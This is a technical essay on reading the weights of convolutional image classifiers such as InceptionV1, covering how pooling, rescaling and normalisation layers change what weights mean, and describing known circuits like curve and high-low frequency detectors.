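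Another approach compares the image with a reference image. If the pooled value is higher in the image than in the reference, the rule in *ONNXExplainer* (2023) assigns the increase to the position of the maximum in the image. If it is lower, the rule assigns the decrease to the position of the maximum in the reference. Suppose A's activation in the reference is 5 at the bottom left and zero elsewhere. The pooled value is then 2 lower in the image, and the rule assigns this decrease to the bottom left, where A's activation in the image is zero. A method that uses the recorded winners would assign nothing to that position.

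### The algebraic objection to max pooling

Armenta and Jodoin object to max pooling on more general grounds. They represent a network as a directed graph with a weight on every edge, where each unit sums its weighted inputs and applies a function to the result. Average pooling fits this description because it is a sum in which every edge has weight $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of positions. Max pooling needs a separate rule for combining the inputs, and they conclude that it breaks the algebraic structure of the computation.

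Rectification is also nonlinear, but it acts after the inputs are summed, so each input still contributes separately to the pre-activation. With max pooling, whether an input contributes at all depends on the other inputs. This is a loss for anyone reading weights, but the objection is narrower than it sounds, because their main theorem, which says when two networks with different weights compute the same function, still holds with max pooling. I don't think their framework supports existing doubts about max pooling, though they suggest it does. Those doubts come from max pooling discarding the exact location of a feature, and average pooling discards it too.

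### Stripes in the last convolutional layer

Pooling can also affect which weights a network learns. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. They found the stripes in unit after unit when they factorised the filters down to three channels and printed them in colour. No individual weight was unusual, but the pattern was so uniform that they first took it for a bug. A striped filter distinguishes above from below strongly, but left from right hardly at all.

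They hypothesize that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy. Many networks end with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole grid. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced this design and listed summing out spatial information as an advantage, because it makes the network less sensitive to where an object is. But the layout of a scene can still be useful for classifying it.

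A filter could preserve information about layout that averaging would otherwise remove. In a grid with one column and two positions, one containing sky and the other grass, the sky and grass channels each average 0.5, whichever is on top. A unit can distinguish the two orders if it has a weight of +1 for sky one position above, a weight of +1 for grass at its own position, and a bias of −1. If the sky is on top, the unit's activation is 1 at the lower position and 0 at the upper one, so its average is 0.5. If the grass is on top, its activation is 0 at both positions, so its average is 0.

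To test the hypothesis, Petrov and colleagues built a simplified network with six groups of convolutions, global average pooling and a final fully connected layer, meaning one with a separate weight for every input. It reliably produced stripes in its last convolutional layer, 5b, and usually in the two layers before it. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| rotate the training images by 90° | stripes become vertical |
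| remove global average pooling | stripes disappear; the final layer has 49 times as many weights and the network overfits |
| average along each row only, keeping vertical position | stripes disappear from layer 5b but remain clear in layer 5a, just before it |

The rotation rules out a numerical fault and ties the stripes to the vertical layout of the photographs. Removing the pooling is the strongest evidence that the network needs stripes only when its last step discards position. The row-averaging result fits this explanation less well. It surprised the researchers because the final layer had access to all seven rows, so 5a had no obvious need to encode vertical position. Several other modifications left the stripes in place.

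Petrov and colleagues then retrained the three standard networks with the images rotated and with the pooling removed. InceptionV1 and ResNet50 behaved as expected, but VGG19 kept its stripes when they removed the pooling before its fully connected layers. Even unmodified, VGG19 fits the hypothesis poorly, because it ends with a small max pooling that leaves a 7×7 grid, and its fully connected layers can give each position on that grid different weights. Something other than global averaging must be able to produce stripes.

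Later work has tested parts of the hypothesis indirectly. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small photographs in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to name the cell. The network had no layers after its global average pooling, yet it was right 100% of the time, even on a 7×7 grid. In a second network, they randomly shuffled the channels between the pooling and a final layer. This network named the correct cell on the 7×7 grid only 21.4% of the time, but it still recognised the object 69.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% without shuffling. Position can therefore survive averaging if different channels stand for different places. The experiment doesn't show that stripes provide this code, though, because the networks were trained to report position and the experiment didn't look for stripes.

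Some information about position comes from the edges of the image. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with a border of zeros, called padding. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes filters that learn to detect this border and pass its location to later layers.

Padding can also distort the weights. In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) averaged all the filters in each layer of several networks. The average filter was usually symmetric about its centre, but in ResNet-18 the symmetry dropped sharply at convolutions that move two positions at a time. With the usual image size, these convolutions meet the padding only at the top and left. The asymmetry disappears when they meet it evenly on all sides, so it comes from the layer's arithmetic rather than the photographs. VGG networks avoid the problem by shrinking their grids with max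 pooling instead.

Most units in InceptionV1's mixed5b layer have striped filters. A unit might have positive weights for a feature in the top row and negative weights in the bottom row, so that the feature excites it from above and inhibits it from below. The stripes vanish when the network is retrained without global average pooling, the next operation, so they may have more to do with that pooling than with any one object. A reader could therefore be wrong to conclude from such a filter that the unit detects a particular object with that feature at the top.

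## Normalisation: changed scales, shifted zeros and division by other channels

In the worked example, the target has a weight of +1 from A and −0.5 from B, so A appears to have more influence. Multiplying A's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes A ten times larger on every image. If we also divide A's outgoing weights by 10, the target computes exactly what it did before, as Armenta and Jodoin's result on rescaling implies. But the target's weight from A is now +0.1, so B appears to have five times as much influence as A.

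Normalisation layers complicate the comparison further. Batch normalisation can change a channel's scale and shift its zero, and local response normalisation lets one channel inhibit another without any negative weight between them.

### Weight size depends on the scale of the source

The rescaling works because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$ for any positive $c$. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, state the general rule for a hidden unit. The network's function stays the same under

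$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \to c\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}, \qquad b \to c\,b, \qquad \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \to \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}/c \qquad (c > 0).$$

In a convolutional network, the same $c$ applies to a whole channel. Pal and Rai found that a method for estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are gives different answers for networks that differ only by such a rescaling. Their diagnosis also applies to weights: a quantity that changes under rescaling is a property of the particular weights, not of the function they compute. Rescaling changes the size of a weight but not its sign, because $c$ is positive.

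*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves the rule for rectified networks without normalisation layers, whatever their pattern of forward connections. It also shows that rescaling a unit changes how fast its incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other, so two networks that compute the same function may diverge if training continues. According to *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025), skip connections, like max pooling, do not break the rule. In InceptionV1, the rule holds for conv2d1 and everything from mixed3a onwards. It fails for conv2d0 and conv2d2 because local response normalisation follows them, so scaling up one channel would shrink its neighbours.

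Differences in scale between channels can distort a common way of choosing which connections to examine, which is to take those with the largest weights. *Visualizing Weights* generally chose connections this way. If one source channel runs at a tenth of the scale of another, its weights must be ten times larger to have the same effect, so its connections will rank higher without having more effect.

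The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the typical activation of its source. After rectification, A and B both average 1.25 over the example's four positions, so the products are 1.25 for A and −0.625 for B. Rescaling A changes its weight to 0.1 and its average to 12.5, so the product is still 1.25. Comparing weights into different targets also requires dividing by the typical size of each target.

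"Typical" activation can be measured in several ways, and the choice can reorder the list. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 at 1% of positions and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 0.1, its root mean square is 1, and its mean when active is 10. For a channel with a constant activation of 1, all three are 1. With equal weights, the rare channel is a tenth as important as the constant one, equally important or ten times as important, depending on the measure. Many features are rare, so the choice often matters. The plain mean is suitable for questions about average contributions across many images, and the mean when active for questions about what happens when the feature is present.

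Some methods use activations from the image being analysed. *EXP-CAM* (2025), a method for finding circuits in image classifiers, scores a connection by combining the filter's weights with the energy of the source channel, a measure of how active it is. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) multiplies the source's activation by the gradient of the target with respect to it. Rescaling the source leaves this product unchanged. But the product is an attribution, so a connection with a large weight scores zero if its source is inactive on the image.

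Pal and Rai's own solution needs no images. They rescale every hidden unit so that the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights have a chosen ratio, which gives all equivalent networks the same weights. This removes the arbitrariness for a given ratio, but it doesn't show how active a channel is on photographs, which a reader of weights usually wants to know.

### Folding batch normalisation into a convolution

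Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the operation a year after InceptionV1 as a way to speed up training. During training, it uses the mean and variance of each channel over a small batch of images, so a unit's value on one photograph depends on which others are in the batch. Once training ends, the network uses fixed estimates for the whole training set. A pre-activation $z$ then becomes

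$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the fixed mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned. With everything except $z$ fixed, this is just a multiplication and an addition.

One can therefore absorb it into the preceding convolution. *An Overview of Arithmetic Adaptations for Inference of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) derives the new weights and bias:

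$$\tilde W = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,W, \qquad \tilde b = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,(b - \mu) + \beta.$$

Engineers call this folding and do it to make networks run faster. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes it as a step in preparing networks for devices such as phones. Two files of the same trained network can therefore contain different weights if someone has folded only one of them. Only the folded weights show how much a source changes the value that reaches the rectification.

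Suppose the target's convolution has weights of +1 for A and −0.5 for B and no bias, and is followed by batch normalisation with $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, ignoring $\epsilon$. The multiplier is 1 and the folded bias is −1, so this is the target from the worked example. If $\gamma$ were −2 instead, the multiplier would be −1 and the folded bias +1.

| | Printed weights (A, B) | Folded weights (A, B) | Folded bias | Sum at A = 3, B = 0 | Sum at A = 0, B = 4 |
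|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | +1, −0.5 | +1, −0.5 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| γ = −2 | +1, −0.5 | −1, +0.5 | +1 | −2 | 3 |

The printed convolution weights are identical in both rows, but in the second row A inhibits the target and B excites it. A negative $\gamma$ flips the sign of every weight into the unit. The formula allows $\gamma$ to be negative. *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes filters whose scale factors are close to zero, and it compares absolute values with its threshold because the factors can have either sign. PyTorch's version of GoogLeNet has batch normalisation after every convolution, so anyone reading its weights has to check $\gamma$ for each target first.

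The same caution applies to methods that sort weights by sign. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrite a trained network as the difference of two networks with only non-negative weights. One step separates each filter into its positive and negative parts. Their software can merge batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer. This merging must come before the separation if the two parts are to match what each source does to the target, because a negative $\gamma$ swaps them.

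All the weights into one target share the same multiplier, which is constant across positions. Folding therefore preserves the ranking of a target's inputs and the spatial pattern of a filter, except for a possible flip of sign. Folding changes comparisons between targets. If two targets have multipliers of 0.1 and 2, a printed weight of 1 into the first is equivalent to a printed weight of 0.05 into the second.

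Raw weights in these networks are arbitrary in another way. Multiplying the target's convolution weights by 10 and recomputing the statistics changes $\mu$ to 10 and $\sigma$ to 20, but the folded weights stay the same and the next layer needs no compensating change. The size of a filter's raw weights in a batch-normalised network therefore carries almost no information by itself.

Batch normalisation makes it possible to estimate the scale of a source channel without running images. Over the training set, the normalised pre-activations have mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $|\gamma|$. If they follow a normal distribution and $\beta$ is zero, the average activation after rectification is $|\gamma|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,|\gamma|$. Real channels will depart from this value, but it gives a first estimate of the factor by which to multiply an outgoing weight.

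### Normalising before or after rectification

Ioffe and Szegedy put batch normalisation immediately before the nonlinear function. They argued that weighted sums are more likely than the outputs of a previous nonlinearity to have a symmetric, nearly normal distribution, so fixing their mean and variance should stabilise them better. With this order, rectification comes last, so the next layer receives only values of zero or more and the sign rule holds.

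Not everyone follows this order. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), most of the experiments normalised after the activation function, although one of the training methods did slightly better with normalisation first. When normalisation comes after rectification, it moves the zero. If B has a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, its activations become:

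| B's activation | Normalised value | Contribution (× −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.75 |

When B is silent, it now adds 0.25 to the target through its negative weight. Raising B still lowers the target, so the local causal effect has the sign that the weight suggests. But a contribution of zero now means that B is at its average, not that B is silent. Ying and colleagues sort terms by the sign of weight times input, so they would count B's +0.25 as a positive excitation whenever the target's total is positive, even on an image where B is silent.

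Folding the normalisation forwards into the next convolution restores the old zero, so a silent B again contributes nothing. Here the normalised value is $0.5B - 0.5$, and multiplying it by the weight of −0.5 gives $-0.25B + 0.25$. The effective weight on B's rectified activation is therefore −0.25, and the remaining 0.25 raises the target's bias from −1 to −0.75. This constant belongs to no particular source, so a method that assigns credit only to sources will miss it. That may partly explain why *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) found that summed attributions track class scores less well in networks with batch normalisation.

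If the input to a padded convolution is already normalised, each zero in the padding at the image border is equivalent to a channel at its average level. In the example, the border acts as though B had an activation of 1. After folding forwards, getting the same output would require padding B's channel with ones, because padding with zeros would add 0.25 for every border position that the filter covers. Folding backwards into the previous convolution avoids this problem, because the normalisation then acts on that convolution's output.

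The layout of the network can also make folding harder. *Table-Based Neural Units* (2019) notes that if a normalised output feeds a skip connection or splits into several branches, every convolution directly connected to it has to be modified. An Inception module has four branches, so folding a normalisation layer into what follows would mean changing the first convolution in each. The fourth branch starts with max pooling, so folding works there only if the multiplier is not negative. With a skip connection, the next layer applies the same weight to the sum of a normalised output and another output, so rescaling that weight to suit one would distort the other. *To Fold or Not to Fold* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the network's graph for folding, and an algorithm that updates some layers and reverses the update in others so that the network's output stays the same.

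The statistics must also be the same at every position. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* they did not repeat across positions as the convolution's weights do, so no single filter could have reproduced the combined effect of the weights and the statistics.

### Division by neighbouring channels

Local response normalisation computes its scale afresh for each image. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used it in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It comes after rectification and replaces the activation $a_i$ of channel $i$ at each position with

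$$\hat a_i = \frac{a_i}{D_i^{\,r}}, \qquad D_i = k + \alpha \sum_{j \in N(i)} a_j^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains channel $i$ itself and the channels next to it in the layer's numbering. AlexNet used five channels, with $k = 2$, $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and $r = 0.75$. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the effect to lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells suppress the cells beside them. It reduced the network's error rate by 1.4 percentage points when they counted only its first guess.

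Differentiating with respect to another channel $m$ in the sum gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat a_i}{\partial a_m} = -2\alpha r\,\frac{a_i\,a_m}{D_i^{\,r+1}} \le 0 \qquad (m \ne i).$$

The activations are never negative, so the minus sign makes the right-hand side negative or zero. More activity in one channel can therefore only reduce its neighbours, or leave them unchanged if either channel has zero activation. The expression contains no weights. Hamblin and colleagues mention a similar mechanism at the end of a classifier, where softmax turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a higher score for one class lowers the probability of the others.

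The channels are numbered arbitrarily before training, and the numbering then stays fixed. Which channels inhibit one another in this way therefore depends on their index numbers, and a diagram of only features and weights does not show which channels these are.

#### A positive weight that lowers its target

The effect on a target is easiest to see with simpler constants. Suppose the network divides both A and B by $\sqrt{1 + A^2 + B^2}$, that A stays at 3, and that both weights are now positive: +1 for A and +0.5 for B. Before the bias, the target's input is

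$$T = \frac{3 + 0.5B}{\sqrt{10 + B^2}}, \qquad \frac{dT}{dB} = \frac{5 - 3B}{(10 + B^2)^{3/2}}.$$

| B | A after division | B after division | Target's input before bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.949 | 0 | 0.949 |
| 1.67 | 0.839 | 0.467 | 1.072 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.784 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.953 | 0.763 |

Raising B increases the target's input until B reaches 5/3 and decreases it after that, although the weights alone suggest that it would always increase. B's own contribution keeps growing, but beyond 5/3 the contribution from A, which has the larger weight, shrinks faster. Once B passes about 4.6, the target receives less input than it would if B were zero. With the usual bias of −1, the unit is inactive at B = 0, active at B = 1.67 and inactive again at B = 4, so it detects A together with a moderate amount of B.

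A channel with no weight to the target would inhibit it in the same way, by shrinking A. If A's weight were negative, the same channel would raise the target by weakening A's inhibition of it.

For a 1×1 filter and the full formula, the effect of raising channel $m$ on the target's sum is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_m} = \frac{w_m}{D_m^{\,r}} - 2\alpha r\,a_m \sum_{i\,:\,m \in N(i)} \frac{w_i\,a_i}{D_i^{\,r+1}}.$$

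The first term has the sign of the weight. The second is the side effect through the divisors, and it is zero when $a_m$ is zero. So the sign of a non-zero weight correctly predicts how the target changes when an inactive channel becomes slightly active, but it may be wrong once the channel is strongly active. Each term $w_i \hat a_i$ in the target's sum always has the sign of its weight. In the table, B's attribution is positive in every row after the first, even where raising B lowers the target.

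#### How much this matters in InceptionV1

In the original file, the second of InceptionV1's two normalisation layers has $k = 2$, $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, $r = 0.5$ and a radius of five channels on each side, according to *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1* (liv0617, 2024), a pull request for Lucent, a PyTorch library for visualising networks.

With an $\alpha$ this small, weak activations barely affect the divisor. At activations of 3 and 4, the layer does little more than divide everything by $\sqrt 2$, a factor that could be folded into the next weights. The neighbours contribute as much as the constant $k$ only when their squares add up to 20,000. A single neighbour at about 141 would be enough, and would reduce the channel's output by 29% if the channel were only weakly active. Activations of this size are plausible in the first layers, since the network's inputs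 are pixel values that can differ from the mean by more than 100. We would need measurements on photographs to know how often conv2d2 reaches them.

The exponent also affects whether a channel can inhibit itself. In AlexNet, where $r = 0.75$, it can. If a channel's neighbours are inactive, its normalised output peaks at 52 when its activation is 200 and falls to 46 when its activation is 400. With InceptionV1's exponent of 0.5, raising a channel's activation always raises its own normalised output.

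The constants affect published results. liv0617 found that Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 had the wrong values of $\alpha$ and $k$ in both layers, which changed the network's behaviour without breaking it. With those values, liv0617's plots of how the curve detectors respond to synthetic curves looked very different from the published ones, but they matched once the values were corrected, with no change to the convolution weights. PyTorch divides $\alpha$ by the number of channels in the sum and TensorFlow doesn't, so copying $10^{-4}$ from TensorFlow to PyTorch makes the competition about ten times too weak.

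The order of pooling and normalisation affects which responses are normalised together. After conv2d0, the network pools first, so A's strongest response in a window is normalised with B's strongest response, even if they come from different positions. After conv2d2, it normalises first, which can change which of a channel's responses is largest. Suppose A is 3 at the top left of a window, where B is 4, and 2 at the bottom right, where B is 0. With the simplified divisor, A's responses become 0.59 and 0.89, so max pooling passes on the one that was originally weaker.

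The divisor depends on the image, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce this layer exactly. One can approximate the layer as a fixed scaling by holding the divisor at a typical value. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* makes the same kind of approximation for layer normalisation. Holding the divisor fixed preserves the sign of every weight, but does so by leaving out the competition between channels.

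### Layer, group and global response normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy objected to normalising with statistics from a single example because it discards the absolute scale of the activations, but many later convolutional networks do so. Layer normalisation, as used in the 2022 ConvNeXt networks, subtracts the mean of all channels at a position and divides by their standard deviation. Group normalisation does the same for a group of channels over the whole image. Global response normalisation, from ConvNeXt V2 in 2023, scales each channel according to how active it is across the image compared with the other channels. All three also have a learned scale and shift for each channel.

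| Operation | Can one fold it into the weights? | Does it depend on the image? | Can a silent channel become negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| batch, before rectification | yes | no | no |
| batch, after rectification | yes, with care at the border | no | yes |
| local response | no | yes | no |
| layer | all but the division | yes | yes |
| group | all but the division | yes | yes, unless rectification follows |
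| global response | no | yes | only through the learned shift |

Layer normalisation shifts a silent channel by a different amount on each image. If four channels have activations of 3, 4, 0 and 1, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1.58, so the silent channel becomes −1.26. If the activations are 3, 0, 0 and 0, each silent channel becomes −0.58. With batch normalisation the shift was −0.5 on every image, so it could be folded into a bias.

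Subtracting the mean also changes what counts as a positive weight. Write $m$ for the mean, $s$ for the standard deviation and $\bar w$ for the average weight, with the learned scales already folded in. Then

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{a_i - m}{s} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i (w_i - \bar w)\,a_i.$$

The effective weight is the printed weight minus the average printed weight. If the four channels have weights of +1, +0.5, +1 and +1.5, the average is 1 and the second channel has an effective weight of −0.5. Raising its activation from 4 to 5 lowers the target's input from −0.95 to −1.04, although every printed weight is positive. Centring the weights corrects for this, but the division by $s$ remains and still depends on all the channels.

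In ConvNeXt the sign rule would fail even without this step. Each block applies a separate spatial filter to every channel, then layer normalisation, then a 1×1 convolution, and only then its one activation function, GELU. The inputs to that convolution can therefore be strongly negative.

Group normalisation usually replaces batch normalisation before rectification. When it does, the next layer's inputs are not negative, but the weights into the normalised units are harder to interpret. If a source becomes more active everywhere in the image, it changes the group's mean as well as the unit's own sum. Before the division by the group's standard deviation, the source's effective weight is therefore its weight to that unit minus its average weight to the group.

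Global response normalisation subtracts no mean, but it makes channels compete over the whole image. It measures the size $g_i$ of a channel as the square root of the sum of its squared activations over all positions, and outputs

$$a_i + \gamma_i\,a_i\,\frac{g_i}{\bar g} + \beta_i,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average size over the channels. Take a layer with only A and B, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and let A be 3 at one position and zero elsewhere. If B is silent, $\bar g$ is 1.5 and A's output at that position is 9. If B is 4 at a single position, even in the opposite corner of the image, $\bar g$ is 3.5 and A's output falls to 5.57. With a negative $\gamma$ for A, the same activity in B would raise A's output instead.

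## Reading weights between adjacent layers of InceptionV1

A unit with a 5×5 filter in mixed3b has 6,400 weights from the 256 channels of mixed3a, if one multiplies out the bottleneck between the layers. That is too many to take in as a list. The OpenAI team that published "Zoom In" developed a routine for reducing the weights to a few labelled pictures, and in 2020 and 2021 it published a series of circuits it had read this way.

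### From thousands of weights to a few pictures

The routine starts with one target unit. Fixing the target leaves one small grid of weights for every input channel, and the reader keeps only the channels with the largest grids. The team's diagrams of the early layers rank channel $i$ by

$$\lVert W_{ij}\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{u,v} W[u,v,i,j]^2}.$$

Squaring removes the sign, so strong inhibitors appear in the list beside strong exciters. The ranking also doesn't distinguish concentrated weights from spread-out ones. A grid with one weight of 1 and 24 zeros has a size of 1, as does a grid of 25 weights of 0.2. But a source with an activation of 1 across the whole window contributes 1 through the first grid and 5 through the second.

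The reader then plots the remaining grids as small pictures, side by side. For two families of related units, the pictures form a table with the source units along one edge and the target units along the other.

Two kinds of branch in an Inception module need extra work before plotting. The team plots the product of the two sets of weights when a bottleneck precedes the larger filter. When a 1×1 filter follows max pooling, the team copies its single weight over the 3×3 region that the pooling covers. The resulting picture is easy to misread because the network passes on only the maximum activation in that region. If the weight is 1 and the source has an activation of 1 at all nine positions, a reader might expect a contribution of 9, but the actual contribution is 1.

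The reader then labels each grid with a feature visualisation of the source at one end and one of the target at the other. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) suggests checking such a label by reading the unit's incoming weights, then those of its sources, and so on back to the input image.

A correct name can still give the wrong idea of how later layers use a unit. In mixed3a, for example, some units respond to triangles, and their weights show that they build triangles from lines. But the units they feed into often seem to use them only as detectors of several edges at once.

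Even the large grids may number in the dozens. Many of them look alike, so a factorisation can group them. *Visualizing Weights* recommends one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the weights by

$$W[u,v,i,j] \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ik}\, s_k(u,v,j), \qquad c_{ik} \ge 0.$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the share of channel $i$ in factor $k$, and $s_k$ is a spatial map whose values can be positive or negative. Since the shares can't be negative, all the channels in a factor excite the target at the same positions and inhibit it at the same positions. The reader can therefore treat the factor as one source, with one map and one feature visualisation.

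Factors are convenient, but they don't behave like units, because the network rectifies each channel separately and not their mixture. A factor may also combine unrelated features. If every target has its own factors, the reader has to convert them back into channels before comparing targets.

### Edges, curves and the absence of colour

Weights are easiest to read in conv2d1, where the filters are 1×1 and each connection is a single number. Many filters in conv2d0 are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a certain angle with the light side on a certain side. They almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. If one has a pre-activation of $z$ and we ignore the biases, the other has $-z$, and rectification silences one of the two. A conv2d1 unit that gives both a weight of +1 receives

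$$\max(0, z) + \max(0, -z) = |z|,$$

leaving aside the pooling and normalisation between the layers. It responds to the edge whichever side is dark. Two positive weights here mean "either of these", and the network needs both filters only because rectification throws away half of what each one computes.

The best-known circuit builds the curve detectors of mixed3b. Each of the ten detectors responds most strongly to a different orientation of curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Their main inputs are smaller curve detectors and line detectors in mixed3a.

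Olah and colleagues plotted the 5×5 weights between the small and the large curve detectors. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights trace the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The large detector is excited by short curves that run tangent to its own curve at each point. When the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc where the small curve fits better. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the arc are negative. Rotating the large detector rotates the whole pattern of weights, so understanding one of the ten detectors explains much of the other nine.

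The negative weights from opposed curves could just cancel unwanted responses in the earlier detectors, or they could make opposite curves inhibit the target. The small detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the large ones in mixed3b do not. Suppose a small detector E responds with 1 to its own curve and 0.3 to the opposite one, and its counterpart F does the reverse. A target with weights of +1 from E and −0.3 from F receives 0.91 on E's curve and 0 on the opposite one, so the negative weight only cancels E's unwanted response. With a weight of −1 from F, the target would receive 0.7 and −0.7, so an opposite curve would inhibit it.

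Unit 3b:379 has very low pre-activations on opposed curves, which is evidence for the stronger inhibition. If the weights only cancelled the flaw, these curves would leave the sum roughly unchanged.

Mixed3a also has units that detect black-and-white patches. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so each unit computes roughly "not (this colour or that colour or another)". To be active, it needs a positive bias or some smaller positive weights. With a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 from each of three colour detectors, a single response of 1 reduces the unit's output to zero, and so do three responses of 0.4. The max pooling before mixed3a makes the condition stricter, because a colour response anywhere in the pooled window can suppress the unit.

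Here a negative weight simply counts as evidence against a feature, so colour is evidence that the patch isn't black and white. Reading only the positive weights would miss nearly the whole circuit.

### Fine texture on one side, smoothness on the other

Fifteen units in mixed3a respond when one side of their patch has fine texture (high spatial frequency) and the other is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency). For example, a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background can activate them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these units as a feature the team hadn't expected to find.

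Feature visualisations show what these units respond to but not how the network builds them. The weights show that it places texture detectors with no orientation on opposite sides, rather than combining smaller detectors that already have an orientation. Most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 to unit 110 fall into two groups, one that excites the unit on the left and inhibits it on the right, and one that does the reverse. The same two groups feed the other high-low detectors, with the weight maps rotated to suit each one.

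The team then applied NMF to the weights of six detectors and obtained two factors, one for high frequencies and one for low. The six detectors have 10,368 weights in total, since each has a 3×3 filter on 192 channels. The two factors describe these weights with 492 numbers, because each factor has only a share for each channel and a 3×3 map for each detector.

To check whether the factors were named correctly, the team made artificial images with a single frequency, at many orientations. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. This is a better test than a feature visualisation, which could have shown just one fine texture among many.

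InceptionV1's architecture may partly explain why the result is so tidy. These units sit behind a bottleneck, which already forces the weights through a small number of channels, much as a factorisation does. But the team found similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, some of which lack that bottleneck.

There are two factors partly because the method requires the channel shares to be non-negative. The maps of the two factors are nearly exact opposites, so the low-frequency factor excites where the high-frequency one inhibits. If the shares could be negative, a single factor, "high frequency minus low frequency", would reproduce most of both. Having two factors is still useful to a reader, since each corresponds to something that can be present in an image.

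One input, channel 181 of conv2d2, does not fit the two-factor account neatly. It detects a contrast between textures, so it already has spatial structure. If unit 70 of mixed3a used that structure, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. The weights instead follow the high-frequency map, perhaps because channel 181 responds more strongly to fine texture.

Negative weights from the high-low detectors have a different role in the next layer, mixed3b, where they inhibit some units along a certain direction. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* interprets this as a requirement that the object continue in that direction without a boundary.

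### Windows above wheels

The same reading works on larger objects. Olah and colleagues found that a car-detecting unit in mixed4c has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its filter and from wheel detectors at the bottom. The weights therefore contain a rough layout of a car, which a list of the strongest inputs without their grids would not show.

*Visualizing Weights* also shows a car unit without listing channels. At each position of the filter, the weights form a vector over all the input channels, and one can optimise an image to match that vector. The resulting grid of images has windows above and wheels below. The grid gives a quick overview, but it fails when one position responds to several very different things, because a single image must represent them all.

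Units for dog heads with necks are connected in a similar way. The network has separate detectors for heads facing left and heads facing right, and the weights from a head detector are positive only on the side of the neck where that head belongs. Olah (2020) reports in the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that dropping the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, which is evidence about the circuit's function.

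These examples come from the best-understood part of the network, so their success is poor evidence of how well the method would work on a randomly chosen unit. Olah estimated in the same slides that the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

### Curve detectors written by hand

It is easy to invent a plausible explanation for a picture of weights. As the strongest test of their own explanation, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote the weights of a curve circuit by hand and checked whether it worked. They report the result in *Curve Circuits*.

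They did not copy any numbers from InceptionV1. A small Python program filled in the weights of an empty network, covering hundreds of units over five layers and about 50,000 weights in total. It followed the plan that the team had read from the trained network:

1. Gabor filters detect short edges.
2. Rough line detectors combine the edges.
3. Line detectors and small curve detectors combine the rough lines.
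4. Large curve detectors combine the lines and small curves.

At each stage, a unit has positive weights from units that detect smaller shapes tangent to the shape it should detect. The program needed only one such rule per family because it could rotate the pattern to produce the other orientations, which made it feasible for a person to specify 50,000 weights.

Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves over a range of radii and orientations and measured how the hand-written and trained units responded to each. They describe the match qualitatively, saying that the hand-written units approximate the trained ones across that range. The trained units also tolerate changes in colour, brightness and texture, while the hand-written ones were less robust to colour and texture.

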